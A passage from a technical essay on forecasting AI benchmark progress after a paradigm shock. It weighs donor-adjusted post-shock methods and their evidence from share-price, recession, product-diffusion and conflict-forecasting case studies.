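Scores for the target soon arrive, and the forecaster can then combine them with the donors' prediction by inverse-variance weighting. In the running example, the donors' average predicts the target's effect with a variance of 20, of which 16 comes from the target's own variation and 4 from noise in the average. Suppose that average is 5 points, and the first post-shock score is 11 points above the old trend with a noise variance of 10. The donors' prediction then gets a weight of one third, and the combined estimate is 9 points.

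| Post-shock scores | Weight on donors | Error variance, combined | Error variance, own scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | no estimate |
| 1 | 33% | 6.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 11% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The table assumes a constant effect and independent noise. After four scores the donors hardly matter.

The donors stay useful much longer for estimating a slope change than for estimating a level jump. Two scores taken three months apart, each with a noise variance of 10, give a yearly slope with a variance of 320. If the donors predict the slope change with a variance of 20, they should still get 94% of the weight. With five quarterly scores over a year, the variance of the target's own slope estimate falls to 16 and the donors' share to 44%. So a sensible forecaster would soon estimate the level jump from the target's own scores but keep relying on the donors for the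 slope.

An early score can also be evidence that the donors don't belong in the pool. In the example, the first score should fall within about 11 points of the donors' prediction 95% of the time. If the prediction is 5 and the first score is 25, the forecaster should question whether the donors are relevant before averaging the two numbers. The *postshock* software does none of this yet, and Wang and Eck list updating the donors' relevance from post-shock data as future work.

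### Borrowing from the target's own past

Econometricians more often combine the new data with the target's own earlier record. Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah, in *Efficient Prediction under Model Instabilities*, average an estimate from the full record with one from post-break data alone. The full record gives a precise but biased estimate, and the post-break data give an unbiased but noisy one. For a single coefficient, the best weight on the full record is

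(post-break variance − full-record variance) / (post-break variance − full-record variance + bias²)

Suppose the estimate from the new regime alone has variance 9 and the full-record estimate has variance 1. The full-record estimate gets 67% of the weight if the old regime biases it by 2, but 7% if the bias is 10.

Their simulations had 100 observations with a possible break after the 60th. Combining reduced the mean squared forecast error by 3% to 12% when there was no break, but by at most 0.4% with the largest break they tried. In an interview for the University of Kansas' *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (2022), Parsaeian said that a later version of the method at worst matches the estimate from post-break data alone. Even if that is true, it helps little after a paradigm shock, when the post-break data consist of one or two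 scores.

Boot and Pick (2019) argue in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* that forecasters should ignore small breaks, because estimating a break adds variance. In a large set of macroeconomic series, they found far fewer breaks that mattered for forecasting than standard tests detect. A benchmark's earlier scores are therefore most useful when a new training paradigm causes only a small break, and in that case forecasters hardly need to borrow from earlier technology jumps.

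Donor adjustment can be combined with this kind of averaging, since both pull a noisy new estimate toward an anchor. Lee and colleagues' anchor includes data from the old regime, which amounts to guessing that the shock did little. Adding the donors' average effect to the old trend shifts the anchor. If the shift removes most of the anchor's bias, the old data can keep a useful weight.

Intercept correction takes less work, since it only adds the latest forecast error to later forecasts. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, trace most forecast failure to shifts in a series' average level or trend, after which many standard models keep missing in the same direction. If the level has moved permanently by α and ordinary noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is α² + σ² without the correction and 2σ²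 with it, so correcting helps when the shift is larger than the typical noise.

An early correction misses the change in slope. In the earlier example of a 4-point jump followed by 6 extra points a year, it would leave the year-ahead forecast 6 points too low. The correction also carries any error in the latest score into every later forecast. If a developer's launch result is 3 points too high, the error will add 3 points to next year's forecast.

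Corrections of this kind work only if errors persist. In simulations for *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), two versions of error correction did 11% and 21% worse than no correction after a break that made errors much less persistent, but 45% and 38% better after one that made errors more persistent. In every scenario, the corrections performed worse in the first 12 periods after the break than later. A real gain in AI capability should persist, which favours the correction, but a gain from tuning a model to one benchmark may disappear when the forecaster switches to a fresh version of the test.

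### Conditions for similarity

"Comparable shocks" combines several requirements, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Condition | What breaks it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect distribution | The pool consists of minor upgrades, and the target's shock is a major one | k is far from 1 |
| Target inside the donors' range of features | The target was improving faster than any donor | Matching can't remove the bias |
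| Independence | One new chip or model caused several of the donors' jumps | V is larger than it appears |
| Comparable units | Some effects are in percentage points near a ceiling and others in multiples of speed | k depends on the choice of unit |
| Matching horizon | Donors' effects after three months go into a one-year forecast | The adjustment misses most of the slope change |
| Like mechanisms | Similar traits before the shock, but a different cause | A bias that matching can't detect |

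A target can be within the donors' range on every feature without being a weighted average of the donors. Suppose three donors score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on two features, and the target scores (1, 3). Any weighted average of these donors has equal scores on the two features, so no set of weights reproduces the target. The better check is to compute the best weights and measure the remaining mismatch. In Lin and Eck's oil-company example, which matched on five features in standardised units, the best weighted average was still 3.44 units away from the target. No weighted average of the donors matched the shock, so the theorem that similarity weighting is unbiased didn't apply.

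Matching is harder with more features. Five donors can match a target exactly on one or two features fairly often, but almost never on five. A forecaster with a small pool should choose one or two features that plausibly determine the size of the effect and accept that the rest will differ.

No such calculation is available for mechanisms. Wang and Eck warn that a close match on measured features doesn't make the unobserved causes alike. For example, a processor series and an AI benchmark might have had the same growth rate and room to improve before their shocks. If a new manufacturing process then speeds up every program, while a new training method helps mainly with problems whose answers a computer can check, the weights will give a close match but the borrowed effect may still be wrong.

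Forecasters can test a proposed mechanism by checking its other implications. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers should raise mathematics scores more than general-knowledge scores, as it did for o1. A donor with similarly uneven gains is a better guide to a single mathematics benchmark than one with uniform gains. This difference matters less for an index that averages over many skills.

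### Units for a rising, bounded curve

Lin and Eck's method adds effects in the target's own units, which works when all the series are share prices in dollars. A processor benchmark, a chess rating and an AI exam score have no common unit, so the forecaster has to create one.

The way to start is to put each bounded series on a scale without a ceiling, such as log-odds or the ECI. The forecaster can then divide by the series' own earlier speed. Let g be the slope before the shock. The level jump divided by g gives the jump in years of prior progress, J, and the new slope divided by g gives the slope ratio, R. The effect on a target with its own pre-shock slope g is then

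effect after h years = g × (J + (R − 1) × h)

Suppose a donor was gaining 0.3 units a year, jumped by 0.15 and then gained 0.45 a year. Its J is half a year and its R is 1.5. Applied to a target that was gaining 8 index points a year, the same effect is a jump of 4 points plus 4 extra points a year, which puts the target 8 points above its old trend after one year. A forecaster who transfers 70% of the effect would add 5.6 points to the old trend.

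Dividing by g removes arbitrary units but not the effect of a ceiling, so scores should be converted to log-odds first. In the earlier ceiling example, a gain of 2 units of log-odds raised one model's score by 38 points from 50% and another's by 10 points from 88%. If both had been gaining 1 unit a year, the jump is two years of progress for each. In raw points, the first model had gained 23 in the year before and the second 15, so the same jump looks like 1.6 years of progress for the first but only 0.7 for the second, which was nearer the ceiling.

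A forecaster also needs to choose the scale for measuring errors before comparing methods. Clements and Hendry point out that, at longer horizons, one model can have the lower mean squared error on the levels of a series while another has the lower error on its changes.

Using these units means assuming that shocks scale with earlier progress, which is doubtful when there was hardly any. On a stagnant benchmark, g is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no effect even though a new kind of model may be about to raise scores sharply. A donor that had stalled before its shock will have a J of many years. In both cases, a broader index is safer than the individual benchmark because its slope is steadier.

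Slope ratios can be erratic for the same reason. For ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 6, the ordinary mean is 2.4, mostly because of the donor with a ratio of 6. The geometric mean, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite, is 1.6. The ordinary mean is the correct target for squared error on the index, but it may be too noisy to use with four donors. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to shrink it.

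The donor's slope must also cover a period as long as the forecast. A technology that sped up for six months and then returned to its old pace has a high R at six months and an R near 1 over the following years. Calendar time may also be the wrong basis for comparing episodes. Processor speeds took decades to improve by factors that AI systems have covered in a few years, so a year of progress in one field can represent far more investment and many more product generations than a year in the other. If the effect of a new method depends on how quickly developers can scale it up, matching episodes by growth in spending or computing power could bring k closer to 1 than matching them by calendar time.

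## Simulations and single-case tests of the method

Lin and Eck tested their method on artificial series in which a shock added about 52 units on average. They varied the standard deviation between shocks from 5 to 100 and the size of the donor pool from 5 to 25, and repeated each setting 30 times. The table shows the average absolute error of the next-period forecast, with equal weights and ordinary noise of 10.

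| Standard deviation between shocks | 5 donors: unadjusted | 5 donors: adjusted | 25 donors: unadjusted | 25 donors: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.23 | 15.88 | 47.79 | 14.83 |
| 10 | 53.01 | 17.83 | 47.93 | 16.55 |
| 25 | 53.38 | 26.44 | 49.78 | 26.42 |
| 50 | 61.68 | 46.00 | 62.64 | 48.84 |
| 100 | 85.68 | 87.25 | 103.37 | 97.81 |

Adjusting cut the error by roughly half or more when the standard deviation was at most 25, about half the mean effect. Lin and Eck conclude that the advantage was no longer reliable at standard deviations of 50 and 100.

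That conclusion probably says more about the number of runs than about the method. At a standard deviation of 50, the risk condition implies that adjusting should lower the typical error by 24% with five donors and 29% with 25. Lin and Eck simulated each pool size twice, once for each version of their bootstrap, and the adjusted error was lower in all eight sets of runs, by 10% to 34%. At 100 the expected gain is only 3% to 10%, and the adjusted error was lower in five sets of eight. With 30 runs, the standard error of each average is about 12 at that setting, so a gain of this size is invisible. (The tables give a separate standard error for each method. Both methods forecast the same artificial series, so a paired comparison would have been sharper.)

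### What more donors improved

The number of donors made no detectable difference to accuracy. At a standard deviation of 25, the adjusted error was 26.44 with 5 donors, 26.68 with 10, 25.49 with 15 and 26.42 with 25. This fits the theory, which predicts that going from 5 donors to 25 would reduce the typical error by only about 7%, less than the standard error here.

Lin and Eck found that having more donors helped in deciding whether to adjust at all. In leave-one-out trials with a standard deviation of 25, the bootstrap decision was correct 74% of the time with 5 donors and 83% with 25. The same increase in donors raised accuracy from 59% to 64% at a standard deviation of 50, and from 53% to 57% at 100, which is little better than chance. However, pools of 10 and 15 donors did no better than pools of 5.

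The scores at 100 are low partly because each decision is judged by a single outcome. When the standard deviation of the shocks is twice their mean, a forecaster who knew the mean exactly and correctly adjusted every time would still appear wrong about 40% of the time.

Matching donors to the target by their features gained almost nothing, although the simulated shocks depended on 25 features. With a standard deviation of 5, matching gave errors of 16.78, 19.13, 14.09 and 14.83 for the four pool sizes, against 15.88, 20.47, 14.94 and 14.83 for equal weights. With 10 donors and a standard deviation of 100, matching was worse, at 88.81 against 72.33. Small pools can't match a target on 25 features. The target's features also came from the same distribution as the donors', so the equal-weight average had no systematic bias to remove, which may not be true in real forecasts.

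Ordinary noise could also hide the benefit. With ten donors and shocks that barely differed, raising the noise from 5 to 50 narrowed the comparison from 48.84 against 15.72 to 71.22 against 70.31. Some baselines were also poor, because the regression had 27 coefficients and the shock could arrive after only 29 observations.

The simulations always draw the target and donors from the same distribution, so they don't test what happens when the donor pool is badly chosen, for example when the donors' shocks are typically twice or half as large as the target's. Such a mismatch is the main risk for a forecaster who wants to apply the history of processors to language models.

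### ConocoPhillips, 9 March 2020

Lin and Eck's main example with real data is the share price of ConocoPhillips, an American oil and gas company. After trading closed on Friday 6 March 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war, and several US states declared emergencies because of the coronavirus. The task was to forecast Monday's price from the previous 30 trading days.

The donors were five earlier shocks to the same company's shares, with estimated effects in dollars shown in parentheses. Four came from the 2008 financial crisis: the collapse of Bear Stearns in March (−0.92) and, in September, the government takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (−7.06), the collapse of Lehman Brothers (−5.78) and the closing of Washington Mutual (−6.40). The fifth was an OPEC supply shock in November 2014 (−4.21). These donors resemble their target much more than any earlier technology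 resembles an AI benchmark.

In 2026 Wang and Eck reran the case with their *postshock* software. The table gives both sets of misses in dollars.

| Forecast | Miss, Lin and Eck | Miss, Wang and Eck |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9.87 | 10.66 |
| Equal weights | 5.32 | 5.68 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 5.81 | – |
| Matched donors | 5.39 | 5.04 |
| Supply effect plus demand effect, matched | 0.41 | 0.89 |
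| 90% of supply plus demand | – | 0.26 |

The preprint reports an unadjusted miss of 9.87 dollars, but adding each borrowed effect back to its adjusted miss gives 10.20 dollars every time. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

All three simple adjustments removed a little under half of the error. Lin and Eck suggest that the donor pool may have been poor, since market data from a pandemic combined with an oil-price war is hard to find. But a weighted average of past shocks would have underestimated this one whatever the pool, because by their account it was by far the largest price shock ever to hit the company's shares, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Even putting all the weight on the largest donor would have left an error of about 3.1 dollars.

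The case was also an easy test. The price fell about 10.20 dollars below the baseline forecast, so any downward adjustment of less than about 20.40 dollars would have been more accurate than no adjustment. A forecaster who had read the weekend's news and guessed a five-dollar fall would have been as accurate as the adjustment based on the donors.

### Adding supply and demand effects

After reporting the undershoot, Lin and Eck tried a different calculation, reasoning that a supply shock from the price war and a drop in demand might have hit at once. They treated November 2014 as a supply shock and the four 2008 episodes as demand shocks, estimated an effect for each group, and added the two. The misses fell to 0.95 dollars with equal weights, 0.41 with matching and 1.46 with inverse-variance weights.

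The paper doesn't say when the idea for the additive version arose, so knowing the outcome may have influenced the choice. The idea has a respectable source in earlier work by the economist Lutz Kilian, who separated supply from demand shocks in the oil market, and a forecaster could have had it that Sunday evening. But the analysis dates from months after the event, and the additive version appears only after the ordinary one has fallen short. A forecaster working in advance would also have had to reject other reasonable options, such as treating the 2008 crashes as more than a fall in demand. It's best to treat the additive result as a hypothesis that was suggested by this case and needs to be tested on others.

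The additive forecast's accuracy also owed more to luck than it appears. The supply effect is estimated from a single donor, so if all donors are equally noisy, the sum of the supply and demand effects has 6.25 times the variance of the five-donor average. If supply and demand shocks each vary about as much as the five donors did, the additive forecast's error should have a standard deviation of about 4.4 dollars. A miss of less than one dollar would then happen less than a fifth of the time.

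Wang and Eck's last row shows how easily a forecast can be improved once the outcome is known. The sum of their supply and demand effects overshot by 0.89, and multiplying both effects by 0.9 reduced the error to 0.26. In hindsight, the perfect multiplier was 0.92. They call the 0.9 a sensitivity setting, not an estimate, and warn that the software can't identify separate supply and demand effects from so few donors.

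The rerun does remove one concern about the original, that the gain from borrowing depended on seeing Monday's market in advance. The original's formulas call for matching on Monday's own share index and oil price. Wang and Eck matched on Friday's values instead, and the matched forecast's error hardly changed.

### Apple, 11 November 2020

The published version of Lin and Eck's paper added a second example, Apple's share price. Wang and Eck's adaptation uses 25 trading days of data to forecast the closing price on 11 November 2020, around the release of a new MacBook. The donors are three earlier Apple episodes, from June 2017, October 2018 and June 2019. The baseline includes a separate term for an unusual movement on 9 October, so that this movement doesn't distort the trend.

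The share closed at 119.49 dollars. The baseline missed by 3.44 dollars, the equal-weight adjustment by 2.56 and the matched one by 2.36. Both adjustments again helped but fell short, and the improvement of about one dollar is small enough that an ordinary day's trading could produce it. The software's manual, Wang and Eck's *Donor-Adjusted Post-Shock Forecasting* (2026), states that the example is neither a real-time backtest nor an exact reproduction of the original.

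### The 2016 election and the choice of donors

The third case concerns the volatility of IYG, or how much its price fluctuates, on the day after Donald Trump's election in November 2016. IYG is a fund that holds shares in large American financial companies. The baseline is a GARCH model, which predicts tomorrow's variance from recent variances and squared price changes, so it can't reflect an election result until the market has moved.

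Wang and Eck tried three donor pools and compared each forecast with the day's squared return, 1.750 thousandths. The baseline forecast was 0.068 thousandths, about 1/26 of the actual value.

| Donor pool | Matched forecast | Error | Equal-weight forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 election and two Brexit episodes | 1.516 | 0.235 | 1.310 | 0.440 |
| 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections | 0.233 | 1.517 | 0.516 | 1.234 |
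| All three elections and three Brexit episodes | 0.778 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.854 |

Every version beat the baseline's error of 1.682, but the choice of pool changed the matched forecast's error more than sixfold. Equal weights did better than matching in two of the three pools. This is weak evidence against matching, because all six forecasts were too low, so in each pool the method that gave more weight to large shocks was more accurate. A single squared return is also a very noisy measure of variance. If the true variance had been 0.9, near the equal-weight forecast from the full pool, a squared return of 1.75 or more would occur about one day in six.

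Lundquist and Eck's earlier study of the same day used the same three elections but reached the opposite result. Matching put nearly all the weight on 2004 and 2012 and came close to the actual volatility. The plain average did worse because it gave a third of the weight to 2008, when conditions were extreme.

The two studies used different matching features and outcome measures, and the difference in outcome measures may explain much of the reversal. Lundquist and Eck added up squared price changes over 77 five-minute intervals during the trading day, which is more precise but leaves out the overnight jump when the market learned the result. Their reported loss for the unadjusted forecast implies an outcome about five times the forecast, not 26 times. If their baseline was similar to Wang and Eck's, the outcome was about 0.34 thousandths. Measured against that figure, the ranking of Wang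 and Eck's election forecasts, 0.233 and 0.516, would reverse and put matching ahead. AI forecasters face the same difficulty when they choose between a benchmark score and a broader index as the outcome.

Lundquist and Eck also ran 50 versions of their forecast, each omitting at most one of nine features and at most one of four donors, with Brexit as the fourth. They report that the adjusted forecast beat the baseline in every version, but in one version it only tied, because nearly all the weight went to an election with almost no estimated effect. Their loss function favours upward adjustments because it penalises a forecast that is five times too low about three times as heavily as one that is five times too high.

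The date chosen for the Brexit shock affected the forecast more than most of those omissions did. News of the result emerged gradually across time zones, so either 22 or 23 June 2016 could count as the last day before the shock. With the earlier date and nothing omitted, the forecast was within 20% of the outcome, but with the later date it was about 2.4 times too high. Lundquist and Eck responded by leaving Brexit out of their main forecast, whereas Wang and Eck's best pool relied on it. A forecaster faces a similar choice with reasoning models and could date the shock to o1-preview's announcement, the full model's release or the first competing model.

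### Lundquist's formal results

Lundquist and Eck proved that in the simplest GARCH model, the effect of a volatility shock shrinks by a constant factor each day after the shock ends. With the values in their simulations, the factor is 0.92, so half the effect is gone after about eight days. They advise forecasters to err toward a short window when measuring a donor's shock, because later, calmer days dilute the estimate. That advice doesn't apply to AI capabilities, where a short window would miss most of a slope change.

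They also state that the adjusted forecast converges to the true variance as the series get longer, provided the weighted donors match the target's features exactly. This can't be true in general, because their model also gives the target's shock a random part that can't be estimated from the donors. They rely on this claim to show that adjusting never does worse in the long run. In simulations with about 500 runs per setting, the adjusted forecast beat the unadjusted one more often as the features explained more of the shock, though the pattern was faint when the features mattered little.

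Lundquist calls the general version of the method in the thesis "similarity-based parameter correction". The thesis also discusses when human judgement should lead a forecaster to adjust, extend or abandon the default model. The only real application mentioned in its abstract is again the 2016 election.

### How many episodes a real test would need

Wang and Eck describe their examples as "retrospective one-step illustrations of software workflows, not repeated-origin validation." They recommend repeated-origin validation as the next step, which would involve making forecasts from many past dates by a fixed rule and reporting all the errors. They also acknowledge that the software's single adjustment "does not estimate a horizon-specific effect path." Each of the three cases forecasts only the next trading day, so none could have exposed this weakness or provided evidence about slope changes.

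Adjusting helped in all three cases, but researchers tend to study shocks that turned out to be large. When a shock is large, almost any adjustment in the right direction looks good. A fair test would include cases where alarming news came out and little happened.

A test of the method would also need far more cases. Suppose a forecaster could estimate the mean effect exactly from the donors, and the test measured only how often adjusting the forecast brings it closer to the outcome. If the standard deviation of the shocks is half their mean, adjusting helps about 84% of the time, and a researcher would need about a dozen independent episodes for an 80% chance of distinguishing the method from a coin flip. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the success rate falls to 69% and the researcher would need about 40 episodes. If it is twice the mean, the researcher would need about 150. A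 forecaster can't learn which of these ratios applies to changes in technology from the simulations or from three share-price episodes.

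## Forecasting trials with analogous cases in other fields

Researchers in economics, marketing and conflict have tested forecasts that borrow from analogous cases, sometimes on far more cases than three share prices. Most of these trials borrow things like the shape of a sales curve or the outcome of a similar dispute, rather than the effect of a shock. A study of the Covid recession comes closest to donor adjustment, because it corrects forecasts using the errors the same models made in an earlier crisis.

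### Covid forecasts corrected with errors from 2008

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, used the 2008 financial crisis as their only donor. They mainly forecast US GDP growth from the first quarter of 2020 to the end of 2022, using the information available in late April 2020, when monthly data ran through March but the government had not yet published first-quarter GDP. The baseline forecasts came from eleven versions of a model that predicts quarterly GDP from monthly data, each run separately with each of six monthly indicators.

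To measure the donor's effects, they ran the same models from September 2008, when industrial production had just fallen 4.4% in a month, compared with about 5.6% in March 2020. They recorded each model's error at every horizon up to three years, then added it to the same model's Covid forecast at the same horizon. If a model's forecast for the second quarter of the 2008 exercise was 3 points too high, they lowered its forecast for the second quarter of 2020 by 3 points.

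This is donor adjustment with one donor and a separate effect for each horizon, which Wang and Eck's software doesn't yet offer. It avoids double counting by using the same kind of baseline for the donor and the target.

According to the first official estimate, GDP fell at an annual rate of 4.8% in the first quarter of 2020. The table shows the average forecast for each indicator. For the alternative forecasts in the last column, Foroni and colleagues re-estimated the models using only data from 2008 to 2011.

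| Monthly indicator | Unadjusted | 2008 errors added | Crisis years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.33 | −0.54 | −4.22 |
| Employment | 1.98 | 0.91 | −0.63 |
| Corporate credit spread | −0.43 | −2.91 | 1.23 |
| Expected stock-market volatility | −0.34 | −4.66 | −7.56 |
| Survey of purchasing managers | 2.06 | −1.45 | −0.67 |
| Index of financial conditions | 2.99 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
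| Average miss | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Adding the 2008 errors improved five of the six forecasts and cut the average miss by 43%. All six were still too optimistic, so the borrowed correction was too small, as it had been for ConocoPhillips. The six forecasts also predict the same outcome and borrow from the same donor, so they are much weaker evidence than forecasts of six separate episodes would be.

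The correction worsened the forecast from industrial production, which had been the best of the unadjusted forecasts. Several models using this indicator had predicted a deeper fall in the third quarter of 2008 than occurred, so the borrowed error raised the Covid forecast. The correction removed just 1.1 points of the 6.8-point miss in the 2020 forecast from employment, because the employment models had been only slightly too high in 2008. The borrowed error was useful only when a model had missed in the same direction, and by a similar amount, in both crises.

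Re-estimating on crisis years gave a nearly exact forecast with industrial production but missed by 6 points with the credit spread. Neither method was better for every indicator, and a forecaster in April 2020 couldn't have known which combination of method and indicator to trust.

The correction also improved forecasts that economists had made by other means. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had predicted first-quarter growth of 1.68%. Adding the error from the bank's 2008 forecast changed this to −1.44%, about halving the miss. Business investment fell by 8.2%. The investment forecast based on industrial production was already almost exact, and the correction left it about as accurate. The correction clearly improved investment forecasts based on the credit spread or stock-market volatility.

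Results in the other G7 countries were mixed. The correction improved the first-quarter forecast for Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada, while re-estimation came very close for Germany and Japan. For all of 2020, the corrected forecast was closer than the unadjusted one to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2020 projection in five of the seven countries. The exceptions were France and Italy, where industrial production had fallen by 18% and 33% in March and the unadjusted forecasts were already very low. In France, the correction raised the forecast for the year from −8.5% to −2.7%, further from the IMF's projection of −9.8%.

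Foroni and colleagues chose their donor and preferred method after the first-quarter outcome was public. The first version of their study appeared in June 2020, more than a month after the GDP release. Many economists would have chosen 2008 as the donor in April, but the team also tried averaging forecasts, adding terms for past errors and re-estimating on crisis years before recommending the correction. The later quarters are therefore a fairer test.

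### Growth and levels after the first quarter

The study scores only the first quarter, but the later outcomes are now available. The table applies the correction to the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, and compares the result with the first official estimate of each quarter's growth. All figures are annual rates in percent.

| Quarter of 2020 | Median forecast | 2008 errors added | First official estimate |
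|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | −1.7 | −4.8 |
| Second | 2.1 | −7.4 | −32.9 |
| Third | 2.0 | −4.1 | 33.1 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | −0.6 | 4.0 |

The correction improved the forecasts in the first two quarters but worsened them in the next two, because the economy rebounded and the 2008 pattern included no rebound. Over all four quarters, it reduced the mean squared error by only about 8%.

The correction looks much better when judged by the level of GDP. Compounding the original forecasts puts GDP 2.0% higher at the end of 2020 than a year earlier, and compounding the corrected ones puts it 3.4% lower. It was actually about 2.5% lower, so the correction reduced the error from 4.5 points to about 1. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the corrected path fell far too little in the spring and then missed the summer recovery, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Still, forecasters of benchmark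 scores also care about the level on a given date, and by that measure the correction helped.

The correction based on 2008 did worse at longer horizons. Corrected forecasts that used industrial production or employment as the indicator implied that GDP might not regain its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022. Nearly all the unadjusted forecasts from industrial production predicted that it would do so during 2021. GDP recovered in the first half of 2021, so the unadjusted forecasts were more accurate at this horizon.

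Foroni and colleagues reasonably chose the 2008 crisis because it was the closest event in recent decades in the size of its shocks to supply and demand, uncertainty had risen sharply in both crises, and interest rates were again near zero. They acknowledged that the cause was different, that financial conditions were better in 2020, and that governments had responded faster and more strongly. Those differences probably had little effect on the initial fall but a large effect on the recovery. A donor for an AI capability curve could similarly give roughly the right jump in level but the wrong change in slope.

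The corrected forecasts also rose and fell together more closely, which could have given false confidence. The single pattern that best explained all the forecasts accounted for 65% of their variation before the correction and more than 94% after it. But for the first quarter of 2020, the gap between the highest and lowest indicator averages widened from 4.3 points to 5.6, and the recovery that the corrected forecasts agreed on was much too slow.

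### How many analogues to average

The Covid study used only one donor, so it can't show how much averaging helps. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested this on products sold in the United States. They used 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, to forecast yearly sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They checked the forecasts against 210 yearly sales figures.

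Their forecasts came from the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads. If Y people out of a potential market of m have already bought the product, the number of new buyers in the next year is

(p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

where p measures how readily people buy without being influenced by others, and q measures how strongly existing buyers attract new ones. With p = 0.02, q = 0.4 and a market of 1,000, a product with 100 buyers gains 54 in the next year, and a product with 500 buyers gains 110. Goodwin and colleagues estimated p and q from the earlier products and applied the averages to each new one. Their error measure was the average absolute error as a percentage of the product's mean yearly sales.

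| Source of p and q | Error |
|---|---|
| One earlier product, picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar earlier product | 65% |
| The three most similar | 59% |
| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| Regression on product traits | 54% |
| The best single product, identified afterwards | 30% |
| The product's own complete sales record | 14% |

Using all 23 products instead of one random product reduced the error by 23%. The variance formula for a donor average predicts a similar reduction of 28% in the typical error, if the new product and the old ones came from the same distribution and measurement noise were negligible. Under the same assumptions, five donors would reduce it by 23%. Goodwin and colleagues averaged random sets of every size, repeating each draw 1,000 times, and found little benefit beyond five or six products.

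Unlike the Covid study, this one has no baseline that ignores the analogues, because an unlaunched product has no sales history to extend. It therefore provides evidence about how to borrow, but little evidence about whether borrowing beats a trend line. Errors were large under every method, and were worst for personal video recorders, where they exceeded 100% for nearly every way of choosing the analogues.

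*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) also provides evidence on the number of analogues. Experts predicted how eight real conflicts ended, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile telecommunications takeover and a standoff between two countries over a dam. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated their similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one of three to six possible outcomes for the target conflict. The researchers used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

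Forecasts from analogies were correct 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts' unaided judgement and 28% for chance. The analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Experts made 97 forecasts from analogies and 106 unaided ones, but many of them judged the same conflict, so the number of conflicts is a better measure of the sample size. With a sample of eight, the difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

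Experts who thought of at least two analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Averaging can't explain this gap, because the rule used only the most similar analogy. Experts with more analogies had more to choose from, and they may also have known more about such conflicts. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies, accuracy was only 39% or 40%. Averaging therefore helped in the sales curve trial, but in the conflict trial the closest case did better than a vote among all of them. A numerical shock effect is more like a sales curve, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

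### How to choose the analogues

Goodwin and colleagues measured similarity on 13 traits, including price relative to income, portability, expected time to replacement and launch date. The most similar product did not forecast significantly better than a random one, and they found no strong evidence that the three or five most similar products beat random sets of the same size. Some traits did predict p and q in their regression, though. They suggest that irrelevant traits may have cancelled out the benefit of the useful ones, because their matching method weighted every trait equally. This supports the earlier advice to match a small donor pool on only one or two features.

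Product category was no better as a guide. Goodwin and colleagues examined published estimates for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant differences in p and q between the groups after controlling for launch date, market size and length of record. Using average published values for consumer electronics gave errors of 69% or 103%, depending on the source. A forecaster who puts cases in a donor pool because they are all "computing technologies" may be relying on a label that has little to do with the size of their shocks.

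The best single product, chosen in hindsight, would have given an error of 30%, so good analogues often existed, but nobody had a way to find them in advance. A researcher who looks back at a shock and finds one earlier episode that fits well also has the benefit of hindsight, so the fit is poor evidence that a forecaster could have picked that episode at the time.

The later products also spread faster than the older ones, so the regression forecasts put q too low by 0.26 on average. In the earlier example, raising q by that amount increases next year's new buyers from 110 to 175 when half the market has already bought. Word of mouth over the internet and rapidly falling prices may explain the faster spread. Averaging more products from before 1995 can't remove this bias, because they all share it. A donor pool of older technologies may have the same problem.

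Short records also inflated the estimates of q. Each additional year of data lowered the estimate by about 0.009, so a product with ten fewer years of sales data would have an estimated q about 0.09 higher, even if it spread no faster. A forecaster who includes a recent technology as a donor should check whether its estimated slope change depends on how early its record ends.

In this trial, Goodwin and colleagues also set each new product's market size m by fitting the model to its later sales, which a real forecaster would not have. They assumed a company could have learned the market size from surveys. This helped all their methods equally, so the comparison between them is fair, but the errors would probably be larger in real use.

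Green and Armstrong's trial is the cleanest in this respect. They disguised the conflicts, discarded eight responses from experts who recognised one, and fixed the main forecasting rule before checking its accuracy. The experts therefore chose their analogies without knowing the outcome. But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted people who could think of no analogy as unaided. (Those people did slightly better than the other unaided experts, so counting them this way didn't inflate the result.)

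A fixed rule was also more accurate than the experts when they departed from their own analogies. After describing their analogies, the experts gave their own forecasts, and 42% of these were right. In 22 cases, the expert's forecast contradicted the expert's analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right forecast 45% of the time.

Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less experience. Direct experience of the analogy seemed more useful. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the analogy came from the expert's own life or that of someone close, and 37% when it came from other sources, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but that figure is based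 on only 23 forecasts. The nearest equivalent for a technology forecaster is probably to prefer a few episodes with well-understood data over many half-remembered breakthroughs.

### Pooling when the target has its own data

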